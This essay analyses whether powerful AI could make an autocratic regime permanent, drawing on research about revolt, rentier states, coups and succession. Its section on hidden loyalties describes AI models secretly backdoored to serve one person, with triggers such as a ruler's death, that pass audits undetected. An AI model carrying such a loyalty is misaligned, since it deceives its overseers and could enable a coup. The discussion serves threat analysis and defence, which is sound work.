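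Even at the lower success rate, a regime would be far from permanent. Suppose an autocracy faces a major campaign every 20 years on average, and each has a one-in-three chance of overthrowing it. Its risk from revolt alone is about 1.7 per cent a year, which gives it an even chance of surviving about 41 years. If surveillance made such campaigns ten times rarer and cut their chance of success to one in ten, the risk would fall to 0.05 per cent a year, and the regime would have an even chance of surviving nearly 1,400 years. That would be enough for it to last centuries, but for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the risk by another factor of five, even if nothing else threatened it.

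Powerful AI might prevent popular revolt by letting a state watch every citizen as closely as a full-time secret policeman would, which even the Stasi could not do. It might also infer what people thought from behaviour they did not know was revealing. Allan Dafoe, a researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours, includes advanced lie detection among the technologies that could make totalitarian rule more robust. If lie detection worked, people could no longer hide their views from the state but would still have to hide them from each other, so the ruler would know how close the country was to revolt and his subjects would not.

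A ruler with AI surveillance would also know when a concession would serve him better than a crackdown, as China's leaders may have judged when they lifted zero-Covid controls in December 2022. But some shocks, such as a famine or a lost war, would anger nearly everyone at once. People could take to the streets before the police had identified anyone to arrest, and a ruler who could not remove the cause of their anger would need forces willing to fire on the crowd.

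## Would rulers still need their people?

Even in a dictatorship, ordinary people have some power over their government because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Discontent is dangerous to a ruler largely because of this power. A ruler with armed machines would not have to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do. If machines also did most of the work, he would not have to worry about strikes or unpaid taxes either. Even people who had evaded AI surveillance and organised a general strike might then achieve nothing.

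### When soldiers refuse

On 11 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, shot dozens of demonstrators. The next morning, men from one of the regiments that had done the shooting killed their commander and mutinied. Tens of thousands of other soldiers had joined them by evening, and the tsar abdicated three days later. In Iran, after mass desertions, the generals declared the army neutral on 11 February 1979, and the Shah's last government fell the same day.

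East Germany is a less clear case. Before the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989, some members of the factory militias refused to report for duty, so the local authorities could not be sure of their own forces. They never gave the order to shoot, so nobody knows how many men would have obeyed it.

A few refusals are not enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and his army went in under other officers. Troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

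Dictators have had to keep most of their soldiers and officials on their side. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would no longer be true if AI that obeyed the dictator ran the army and the civil service. He would still depend on whoever controlled the machines, but that might be a few dozen people instead of a million soldiers.

### What rulers do when they need fewer people

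Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how a ruler's policies depend on the number of people he has to please. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. To do so, a leader must keep the support of a winning coalition, drawn from a larger group called the selectorate, which is everyone with a say in choosing leaders. In a democracy the selectorate is the voters, but in a dictatorship it may be only party members or army officers. The leader can spend money on public goods, such as honest courts, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to the coalition.

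In their example, a leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs only ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The two options are equally attractive at 50 supporters, so everyone else in the country gets the public good only if she needs more than that.

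A small coalition can also be cheap to keep loyal. Suppose a rival offers the leader's ten supporters $100 each, the whole $1,000 budget, to change sides. Once in power, the rival can choose a different coalition, so if the selectorate has 1,000 members, each defector has only a 1 per cent chance of a place in it. If people value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, a supporter who stays and receives z every year values those payments at 10z. Defecting is worth $100 now plus a 1 per cent chance of later payments worth 9z. The two are equal when 10z = 100 + 0.09z, so z is about $10. The leader can therefore buy the loyalty of all ten supporters for about $100 a year and keep the other $900.

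AI could shrink the winning coalition by replacing soldiers, police and officials. On this theory, the ruler would spend less on schools, courts and hospitals, unless he had some other reason to provide them. But the few specialists who ran his machines might be less loyal than the ten supporters in the example, because a rival would need the same specialists and could not easily replace them.

### Why rulers make concessions

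People outside the coalition still matter if they might revolt. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. After the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, for example, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

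The elites could have offered money instead of votes, but Acemoglu and Robinson point out that everyone knew the elites could easily stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise of money believable because it gave poorer people the power to keep the payments coming. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), they add that the threat of revolution is greatest when people have little to lose, as in a recession.

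As the threat of revolt faded, a ruler would stop making concessions well before revolt became impossible, and could start taking back those he had already made. Suppose an ordinary person has $30 a day under a dictatorship, would have $60 after a successful revolution, and would pay $6 a day to avoid the dangers of taking part. If a revolt has a 50 per cent chance of success, joining it is worth $9 a day to him (0.5 × 30 − 6), and the ruler must offer him at least that much to keep him at home. If the chance is 20 per cent, joining is worth nothing to him, and the ruler need not offer anything.

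Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that Acemoglu and Robinson leave no room for a regime to buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. In their own model, a ruler who faces a revolt can appease people with more public goods, or restrict the press and public meetings to stop people from organising. Restrictions also damage the economy, because businesses need information and communication. If restrictions cut taxable output by a fifth, a government that gets nine-tenths of its revenue from taxes loses 18 per cent of its total revenue, while one that gets a tenth from taxes loses 2 per cent.

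In their data, governments under pressure with income from oil, minerals or foreign aid tended to reduce public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without such income tended to increase public goods and democratise. If AI companies and data centres supplied most of a government's revenue, that revenue might have the same effect as oil income.

### What oil states show

Oil-rich states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments keep taxes low and spend generously, it paid for security forces, and it brought growth without the industrial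 and service jobs that tend to create demands for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and some might have been autocracies anyway. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became more democratic.

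Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's data, that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, which went to governments once they nationalised the industry. A study that begins in 1800 might therefore miss the effect, and modern oil states are the better comparison for a government that controlled its own AI industry.

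Researchers still dispute oil's political effects, but they agree more that it helps existing autocracies survive than that it turns democracies into autocracies. It is less clear that oil protects autocracies from their people. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that more oil income made an autocracy less likely to lose power to a rival autocratic group, but did not clearly make a change to democracy less likely. They suggest that the money helps prevent coups, since oil-rich dictatorships spend more on their armies.

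Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, estimated how non-tax revenue affects a leader's risk of losing office. For leaders with small coalitions, non-tax revenue worth an extra 10 per cent of national output cut that risk by about half. The same amount of oil income cut it by about 20 per cent, although neither oil nor aid had a statistically significant effect once the model included both. Such revenue did not reduce the risk for democratic leaders.

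Even the larger effect would be far too small to make a regime permanent. If it applied to whole regimes, it would cut a 2 per cent annual risk of falling to 1 per cent. A regime with that lower risk would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. But oil states still need soldiers, police and workers, so they show only what happens when a ruler can do without taxes.

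Some oil states treat their people well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person in annual resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

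Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, began doing so while fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. By their reasoning, if an autocracy used AI surveillance and armed machines to remove the threat of revolt, its ruler could be as rich as the sultan but would no longer have this reason to share the wealth.

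### Losing leverage without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their leverage even if nobody tried to take it. Governments would replace officials with AI because it was cheaper and faster, and would automate their armies because rival states were doing so. Each decision might look sensible, and citizens might enjoy less crime and better services, but the government would have less and less reason to do what they wanted.

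They describe three ties between rulers and their people that AI would weaken. If AI produces most of the income, the state no longer needs a skilled and productive population to tax. If AI runs the security forces, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers and police will refuse orders, or that cruelty will anger the communities they come from. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

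Kulveit and colleagues also point out that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law. Those governments needed educated workers, who later helped bring about democracy. A government with millions of AI experts would not need to take that risk.

Another version of the argument compares AI with oil and predicts an "intelligence curse". Its proponents expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and people have to extract and guard it, whereas AI keeps improving and could eventually do its own physical work through robots. They think Norway escaped the oil curse because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. By that reasoning, an autocracy that got powerful AI would be unlikely to escape the intelligence curse.

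As a remedy, *Position* recommends that governments tax AI and share the proceeds soon, while they still have a reason to. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on such payments depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state threatened to cut off their income, they could not respond by threatening to withhold taxes.

All this could happen in a democracy too. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and fears that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears. But citizens of a democracy would already have the vote, and could use it to pass protections while their government still needed them. People under a victorious autocracy would first have to gain the right to vote, while their bargaining power shrank.

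### Who would still be indispensable?

An automated state would still need some people to repair power stations, run chip factories and maintain drones, and a small group can have a great deal of leverage if nobody can replace it. Even a government funded by oil depends on the workers who pump it. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's production from about 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. They were a tiny part of the population, but they deprived the Shah of most of his income and helped to bring him down.

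But indispensable workers may use their leverage only for themselves. Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler would pay them well and neglect everyone else. Iran's oil workers struck for the revolution as well as for better pay, partly because they shared their neighbours' grievances. A smaller group of indispensable workers would have fewer neighbours and relatives. If China's rulers still needed 14 million people, each with ten close relatives outside the group, they would have to avoid angering about 150 million people, roughly a tenth of the population. If they needed only 100,000, the figure would be 1.1 million, less than a thousandth of the population.

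Foreign suppliers could have leverage too. A country that imported its chipmaking machines would have to stay on reasonable terms with their makers. But those suppliers would be more likely to ask for money or security than for democracy in another country, and a regime that ruled the world would control them as well.

A ruler might also look after people he did not need, because he wanted their admiration or sincerely believed that he governed for their benefit. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a government could double everyone's present income with a fifth of that larger output or less. This is a good reason to doubt that automation must lead to mass poverty. But people who relied only on the ruler's goodwill could do nothing if he or a successor changed his mind. Comfortable people may also be less inclined to revolt, so a generous autocracy could last longer than a cruel one.

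### How far has automation gone?

No government in 2026 could do without its people. In Ukraine, drones have taken over much of the killing, but Amodei noted in January 2026 that they were not yet fully autonomous. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, but people controlled the machines remotely, and both armies still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Iran's government relied on men who were willing to shoot when it crushed the protests of January 2026.

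Policing has changed even less. Chinese cities have tried patrol robots, but China still has about two million police. Recognising a suspect is much easier to automate than searching a flat or making an arrest.

AI has gone furthest in office work, especially programming. Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met now have AI do almost all their coding. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Even if he is right, governments would still depend heavily on people's earnings. In China, personal income tax made up only about 8 per cent of tax revenue in 2024, but the largest tax, value-added tax, falls on goods and services that people buy mostly with their wages.

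Robots are much further from replacing manual workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots worldwide at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 800 workers. China had about two million, or one for every 360 workers. Most are fixed to a factory floor, where they weld, lift or assemble, and they could not repair a power line or guard a prison.

The number of industrial robots grew by about 9 per cent in 2024. At that rate, it would take about 60 years to reach a billion. If the number doubled every year, it would take less than eight. Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them, so he thinks physical work will protect people's jobs only briefly. But the regime would still need human workers until robots could build the factories and mine the metals needed to make more robots.

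An autocracy that won the AI race would therefore probably stop needing clerks and analysts years before it stopped needing electricians, miners and soldiers. During those years, strikes and mutinies could still bring it down, so its rulers would have good reason to treat those workers and soldiers well until robots could replace them.

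## Could AI secure succession and elite loyalty?

Even if machines replaced most of a ruler's soldiers and workers, the few people who controlled the machines could still turn them against him. Insiders have been the main danger to modern dictators. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose manner of removal he could establish, members of their own regimes removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

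These figures are for leaders, and a regime can survive the loss of its leader. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years after Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Khrushchev in 1964. A coup that split the regime would be a greater threat to lock-in. Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE without an adult heir, and his generals fought for about forty years and broke his empire into rival kingdoms. If a hegemon's generals broke it up in the same way, each with a share of its drones and data centres, the world would have independent powers again, though perhaps none of them would be free.

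### Armed allies and impatient heirs

Svolik starts from the fact that no court can enforce a dictator's bargains with the allies he relies on. If the dictator tries to take more than his share of power, they can stop him only by threatening to overthrow him. A general strong enough to protect the dictator can therefore also remove him.

A few dictators escape this problem by taking so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and thinks they are rare because a ruler has to survive several grabs for power, any of which might provoke a coup. Those who succeed tend to lose office for reasons other than a challenge from their allies. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. Even if an autocracy had no foreign rivals and AI surveillance prevented revolts, its ruler could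 still die in office, and somebody would have to succeed him.

A ruler faces danger whether or not he names a successor. If he names nobody, his officials cannot expect anyone to reward their loyalty after he dies, so they prepare for a power struggle and may strike before his death. Peter the Great gave Russian tsars the right to choose any successor, then died in 1725 without naming one. Over the next four decades, guards regiments repeatedly decided who would rule. But if the ruler does name an heir, he creates someone who gains from his death and attracts supporters in the meantime. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

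Most regimes survive the death of a ruler in office. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz estimated in 2016 that about a quarter collapse afterwards, either into democracy or into a new autocracy. To last a thousand years, a regime that changed rulers every 20 years would have to survive fifty successions. With a 25 per cent risk of collapse at each one, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to cut the risk at each succession to about 0.2 per cent.

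### What kings and parties learned

The longest record of attempts to solve this problem comes from European monarchies. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) compared 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. Some elected their monarchs, usually with a small elite choosing from a royal family. Others passed the throne to the ruler's next brother. The study counts a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

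| Who succeeds | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between ruler and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elected candidate | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

An eldest son gives the elite one obvious person to unite behind. He is also young enough to wait for the throne, whereas a brother close to the ruler's age may never rule unless he seizes it. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have lost their thrones as those succeeded by sons. Rulers also fared worse when brothers inherited than when successors were elected, so Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one his own age.

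Kings who were already secure may have been the ones able to introduce primogeniture, which would make its effect look larger than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same states, and found that the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. A related study of 28 states, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), looked at monarchs who died naturally, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but much less where the throne was hereditary.

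Under primogeniture, the heir might be a child or incompetent. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* points out that election and brother inheritance produced adult rulers who were readier for battle. In the long run, stability seems to have mattered more than having a capable ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell found that all 11 states that never adopted primogeniture had lost their independence by 1801. Of the 19 that practised it throughout, 10 survived, and most of the others merged peacefully with another kingdom when one person inherited both thrones.

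Even primogeniture, the best of these rules, was far from a guarantee against deposition. The averages in the table imply one deposition for every 135 years of rule under primogeniture, or about seven in a thousand years, compared with one every 25 years under election and one every 16 under brother inheritance.

Few modern autocrats are kings, but some have adopted succession rules that work similarly. Frantz and Elizabeth Stein argue in *Countering Coups* (2017) that such rules protect dictators because ambitious officials who expect a turn in power gain more by waiting than by plotting, which makes them harder to recruit into a coup. Anne Meng, who studied African autocracies between 1960 and 2010, found that power changed hands more peacefully where the constitution set out how to replace the leader. The evidence is less clear than for the monarchies, because a ruler may agree to name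 a successor only once a coup is already unlikely. The rules also offer nothing to a colonel who is not in line for power and wants to replace the whole regime.

A ruling party can give many more people a reason to wait. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held power for 71 years, and for most of that time each president served one six-year term and chose his successor. A minister who was passed over could hope to be chosen six years later. Svolik adds that regular meetings of a politburo or similar committee let a ruler's allies see what he is doing, which makes them less likely to launch a coup over a false rumour and more likely to notice a real attempt to take their power.

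### Xi Jinping's missing heir

When Svolik published his book in 2012, he could use China as an example of regular leadership change. Jiang Zemin had handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in November 2012. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. The more important post of party leader had never had a formal term limit, but the vote made clear that Xi did not plan to leave on his predecessors' schedule. He began a third term as party leader in October 2022, and he turned 73 in June 2026 with no obvious successor.

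Xi has also removed many of the officers he appointed himself. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, consisted of Xi and six generals when his third term began. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had expelled or begun investigating five of the six, including Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whom many observers had considered a close ally of Xi.

The purges suggest that Xi is powerful enough to remove almost anyone, which would make him an established autocrat in Svolik's sense. But they also suggest that he does not trust the people he armed, and the surviving officers have learned that his favour may not protect them. By not naming an heir, he avoids creating a rival but makes a struggle after his death more likely. If China won the AI race under Xi, it might face that struggle within ten or twenty years, possibly before it had secured control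 over other countries.

### Who watches for the ruler?

AI would make it easier to watch the elite. A government that could monitor a billion citizens could monitor a few thousand officials far more closely, and look for changes in whom they met or what they said in private. 80,000 Hours suggests that lie detection could also help a regime hire only true believers and dismiss those who stop believing.

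Past rulers also had secret police who watched the elite, but the secret police sometimes joined plots against the ruler. The head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, helped remove Khrushchev in 1964. In 1979 the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who overthrew Tunisia's president in 1987, had run the country's security service.

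A ruler might have the AI report directly to him instead of through a security chief. But engineers would still have to install and repair it, train new versions and decide which data it received, and few rulers could check this work themselves. An engineer who made the system overlook one general's phone calls would be as useful to a plotter as a disloyal security chief, and much harder to notice. The ruler could have two teams of engineers watch each other, as dictators have done with rival secret police, but he would need to stop them from cooperating.

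### Who can give the order?

The ruler could also build an army of machines that obeyed only commands authorised with a cryptographic key, which only the ruler would hold. Human soldiers sometimes follow their officers against the government, but a general without the key could not order the machines to seize the palace. This might prevent most coups of the kind that soldiers have staged in the past.

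Anyone who obtained the key to a machine army would also control all of it, because the machines would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials who wanted to remove Gorbachev cut the telephone lines to his holiday home and took the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. They failed within three days, partly because many soldiers refused to use force for them.

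Automation would therefore reduce the number of people a plotter had to recruit. Suppose each person he approaches has a 10 per cent chance of giving the plot away. A coup that needs 20 people then has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret, and one that needs three has a 73 per cent chance. With fewer people to watch, the ruler might catch each plotter more often. But each person's chance of giving the plot away would have to rise to about 50 per cent to make the three-person coup as likely to be exposed as the larger one.

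The ruler could make theft harder by splitting the key among five people, so that any three could give an order together. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least three would join would be below 1 per cent. But their decisions would not be independent, because someone who learned that two others had joined might join too, for fear of ending up on the losing side. And if the ruler needed the key-holders' agreement to act, they could refuse him, so he would again be sharing power with allies who could threaten him.

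### Hidden loyalties

A plotter might not need the key to the machines if he could influence how engineers trained them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, including in a democracy. One way is through a hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for one person. The paper points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter would not have to corrupt every machine. AI systems with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on if they helped build the next generation.

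There is early evidence that AI models can be given secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that developers can already train simple ones into open-weight models, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs would miss them. They also mention a commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Consulting someone's views falls far short of helping them overthrow a government, and nobody has shown that a secret loyalty would work reliably in an army.

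Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that secret loyalties could differ in what activates them and in how much discretion the model has. At one extreme, a narrow trigger would set off an action fixed in advance. At the other, the model would keep assessing its situation and decide for itself how to help. A narrow trigger would suit a plotter willing to wait, because his models could obey the ruler and pass every test for twenty years, then change sides on news of the ruler's death.

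The ruler could use the same method against his colleagues, letting the party believe that the army's AI served the whole party while it secretly served him. But he would need engineers to do it, and they would then know how to do it for somebody else.

Kwon and colleagues think it helps defenders that a hidden loyalty must favour someone in particular. Investigators could test whether a system treated orders that harmed the security chief differently from orders that harmed other ministers. A democracy could ask several independent bodies to inspect the same system and publish what they found, but an autocrat would find it hard to choose investigators. If he let many people inspect his army's AI, more people would learn its weaknesses, and if he let only a few, he would depend on them.

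### Orders from a dead ruler

Rulers have often tried to settle the succession in writing. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin urged his party to remove Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders read the notes after Lenin's death but kept Stalin in the post. Sultan Qaboos of Oman had more success. He had no children, and he knew an heir could overthrow a ruler because he had deposed his own father in 1970. He named a successor in a sealed letter, which the royal family opened when he died in January 2020. His cousin Haitham became sultan the next day.

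The sealed letter dealt with both dangers. No crown prince could gather supporters, because nobody but the ruler could be sure who he was, and the family had a single name to unite behind when the ruler died. But it worked only because the family chose to respect it. An AI system could enforce such a letter by transferring control of the army to the person named in it and ignoring everyone else. If officials were sure this would happen, they would have much less reason to strike first.

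Officials could be sure of the succession only if nobody could alter the system after the ruler's death. If the security chief could change the named successor, rivals would fight for control of the system instead. If the ruler also wanted to control policy after his death, even the heir would have to be unable to alter the system. Otherwise, an heir could cancel a permanent ban on private newspapers, for example, as soon as he took power, just as Khrushchev and Deng abandoned much of what Stalin and Mao had built.

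The ruler could reserve the right to change the plan while he lived, but then a plotter could try to impersonate him or force him to change it. The system would also have to determine when he was dead or unfit to govern. Ben Ali removed Tunisia's president by having doctors certify that the president was unfit, and a plotter might trick an AI into the same conclusion with false medical data. Requiring more proof might leave the country without a commander while the ruler lay in a coma.

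A ruler might therefore refuse to build such a system. He would have to give a machine the power to end his rule, relying on engineers whose advice he could not check, for a benefit that would come only after his death. His allies might also object. A system that let the army function without its generals would make them expendable, and Svolik's argument suggests that they would do better to rebel before it was finished.

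Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more gradual route. A dominant regime could begin with a system likely to keep it stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it last longer. The ruler wouldn't have to hand over everything at once, and his allies might not see any single step as worth a coup. But someone could still change the system during those decades.

### Could the ruler simply live longer?

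Advances in medicine that let a ruler live much longer would make successions rarer. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. If each ruler lasted 200 years, a regime would face only five successions in a thousand years, and a risk of about 2 per cent at each would give it a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. Sandberg's figure of only four extra years applies if coups and other dangers stay as they are, so a ruler who had already used AI to prevent those would gain much more.

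But longer lives would give an heir less reason to wait. Suppose he values a reign that starts next year at 95 per cent of one that starts now, and that a failed coup would leave him with nothing. If he expects to inherit in 20 years, a coup is worth trying only if it has more than a 36 per cent chance of success (0.95²⁰). If he expects to wait 100 years, a 0.6 per cent chance is enough. The ruler could respond by naming no heir, or by giving the treatment only to people who stay loyal. An official who could live for centuries would then have much to lose by betraying him. But the ruler would depend heavily on the doctors who supplied the treatment. Stalin had several of the Kremlin's leading doctors arrested in the months before he died.

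### An institution with no heirs

The most complete solution would be to have no successor. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions in which AI systems do all the necessary work and pursue a founder's goals indefinitely. The founder might leave a digital copy of his mind, if scientists learn how to make one, or an AI that had questioned him at length about what he would want. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of either and explain the situation to it. That copy would have experienced nothing since the founding, so its goals could not have drifted.

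A copy that remembers nothing would depend on what others told it. Whoever briefed it could claim that the founder's old enemies had returned, or leave out whatever might make it object. Forethought proposes starting several copies, briefing each one differently and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. This would make deception harder, but not if the same person controlled the archives and sensors used for all the briefings.

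If AI systems maintained the archives, the sensors and one another, there might be no human insiders left to plot against the regime. This would solve the succession problem, provided that the systems kept following the founder's instructions. But nobody in the country would rule it, including the founder's family and party, so a ruler who wanted his son to inherit power would not choose this arrangement.

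### One death, two successions

Suppose the 82-year-old ruler of an AI-equipped autocracy dies after a stroke without having named an heir. His security chief runs the surveillance system, a general commands the drones, and the deputy party leader expects to take over.

The security chief learns of the death first and keeps it quiet. He remembers Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, whom the other Soviet leaders arrested less than four months after Stalin died and later had shot. To avoid the same fate, he blocks the general's access to the drone network. The general concludes that a coup has begun and orders a loyal unit to seize the nearest data centre. Neither man meant to break up the regime. They may still reach a deal with the deputy leader, as most elites do, but if they don't, each will control part of an army that never refuses orders. On Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's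 estimate, the regime has about a 25 per cent chance of collapse.

Suppose instead that the ruler had left a sealed succession plan with an AI system that his officials could not alter. When the system detects his death, it notifies all three men at the same moment. It names as his successor a 50-year-old provincial governor whom none of them suspected, and gives her sole command of the drones and the surveillance system. The general and the security chief can no longer use either, so both accept her as ruler. The plan could still fail if an engineer had secretly made the system loyal to someone else, or if the three men refused to believe that the ruler was dead. Suppose these risks add up to a 5 per cent chance of collapse.

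If a new ruler's engineers can change the AI system she inherits, she may keep it to protect her own choice of heir, but her predecessor's policies will last only as long as she likes them. If they can't change it, she has to govern under his instructions and has good reason to spend her reign looking for a way around them.

Even if the risk at each succession fell from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, the regime would have only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty successions. That assumes every ruler left the system in place. If each had a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down for good, the chance that all fifty would keep it is about 0.5 per cent.

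## Would misjudgement or unreliable AI bring the regime down?

A regime whose people could not revolt and whose elites stayed loyal might still ruin itself. Its rulers could make a catastrophic mistake because they believed false reports. Its AI systems could stop obeying it at any time, and over a longer period the regime could drift from its founder's aims.

### How false reports caused a famine

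In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials knew that the government wanted record harvests and that doubters risked punishment, so they reported record harvests. The government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes for that year, but later put the true figure at 200 million.

Small exaggerations could have been enough to produce this error. Reports passed through about six levels, from the production team up to the province. If each level added 11 per cent, the figure reaching Beijing would be 87 per cent too high (1.11⁶ ≈ 1.87), which is close to the actual exaggeration. A quota meant to take a quarter of the grain would then take 47 per cent of it. In 1959 the harvest was smaller and the state took nearly 40 per cent of it, although it sold some back to the villages. It also kept exporting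 grain. Most estimates of the famine's death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

Mao did hear the truth from at least one senior colleague, the defence minister Peng Dehuai, who described the campaign's failures to him in a private letter in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of officials who shared Peng's doubts, which made honest reports rarer just as the famine worsened.

The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how dictators get into this position. In its account, repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he starts to choose subordinates for loyalty instead of competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. In cases such as the Great Leap Forward, according to the paper, people who knew better had no chance of stopping the leader.

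### AI that learns from frightened people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this problem worse, though some writers had expected it to solve the problem by reading what citizens wrote and working out what they wanted. A democracy learns about its mistakes from elections, the press and the opposition. A dictatorship's AI has to learn from statistics that ambitious officials have manipulated and from citizens who are afraid to speak. The leader also decides what the AI should look for, so its results tend to reflect his prejudices.

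Such errors can produce data that seems to confirm them. Suppose two towns have equal numbers of dissidents, but last year the police made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other, only because they distrusted the people of the first town and sent more officers there. If software now assigns officers in proportion to past arrests, and every officer makes the same number of arrests, next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, and the software will seem to have been right. Farrell and colleagues point out that in a democracy, people who suffer from a biased system can protest and have some chance of getting it changed.

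Data can also mislead a government when officials know which numbers it tracks. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI, but some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city flats, where they fell back into poverty. Xi later questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admitted that the earlier essay had made "plausibility claims". He found better evidence in the work of Eddie Yang, a political scientist who tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Yang used a Chinese social media company's real model for scoring the political sensitivity of posts. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract of *Will AI boost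 autocratic regimes?* (2023). Repression leads people to censor themselves, so they don't write the sentences that the software needs to learn from.

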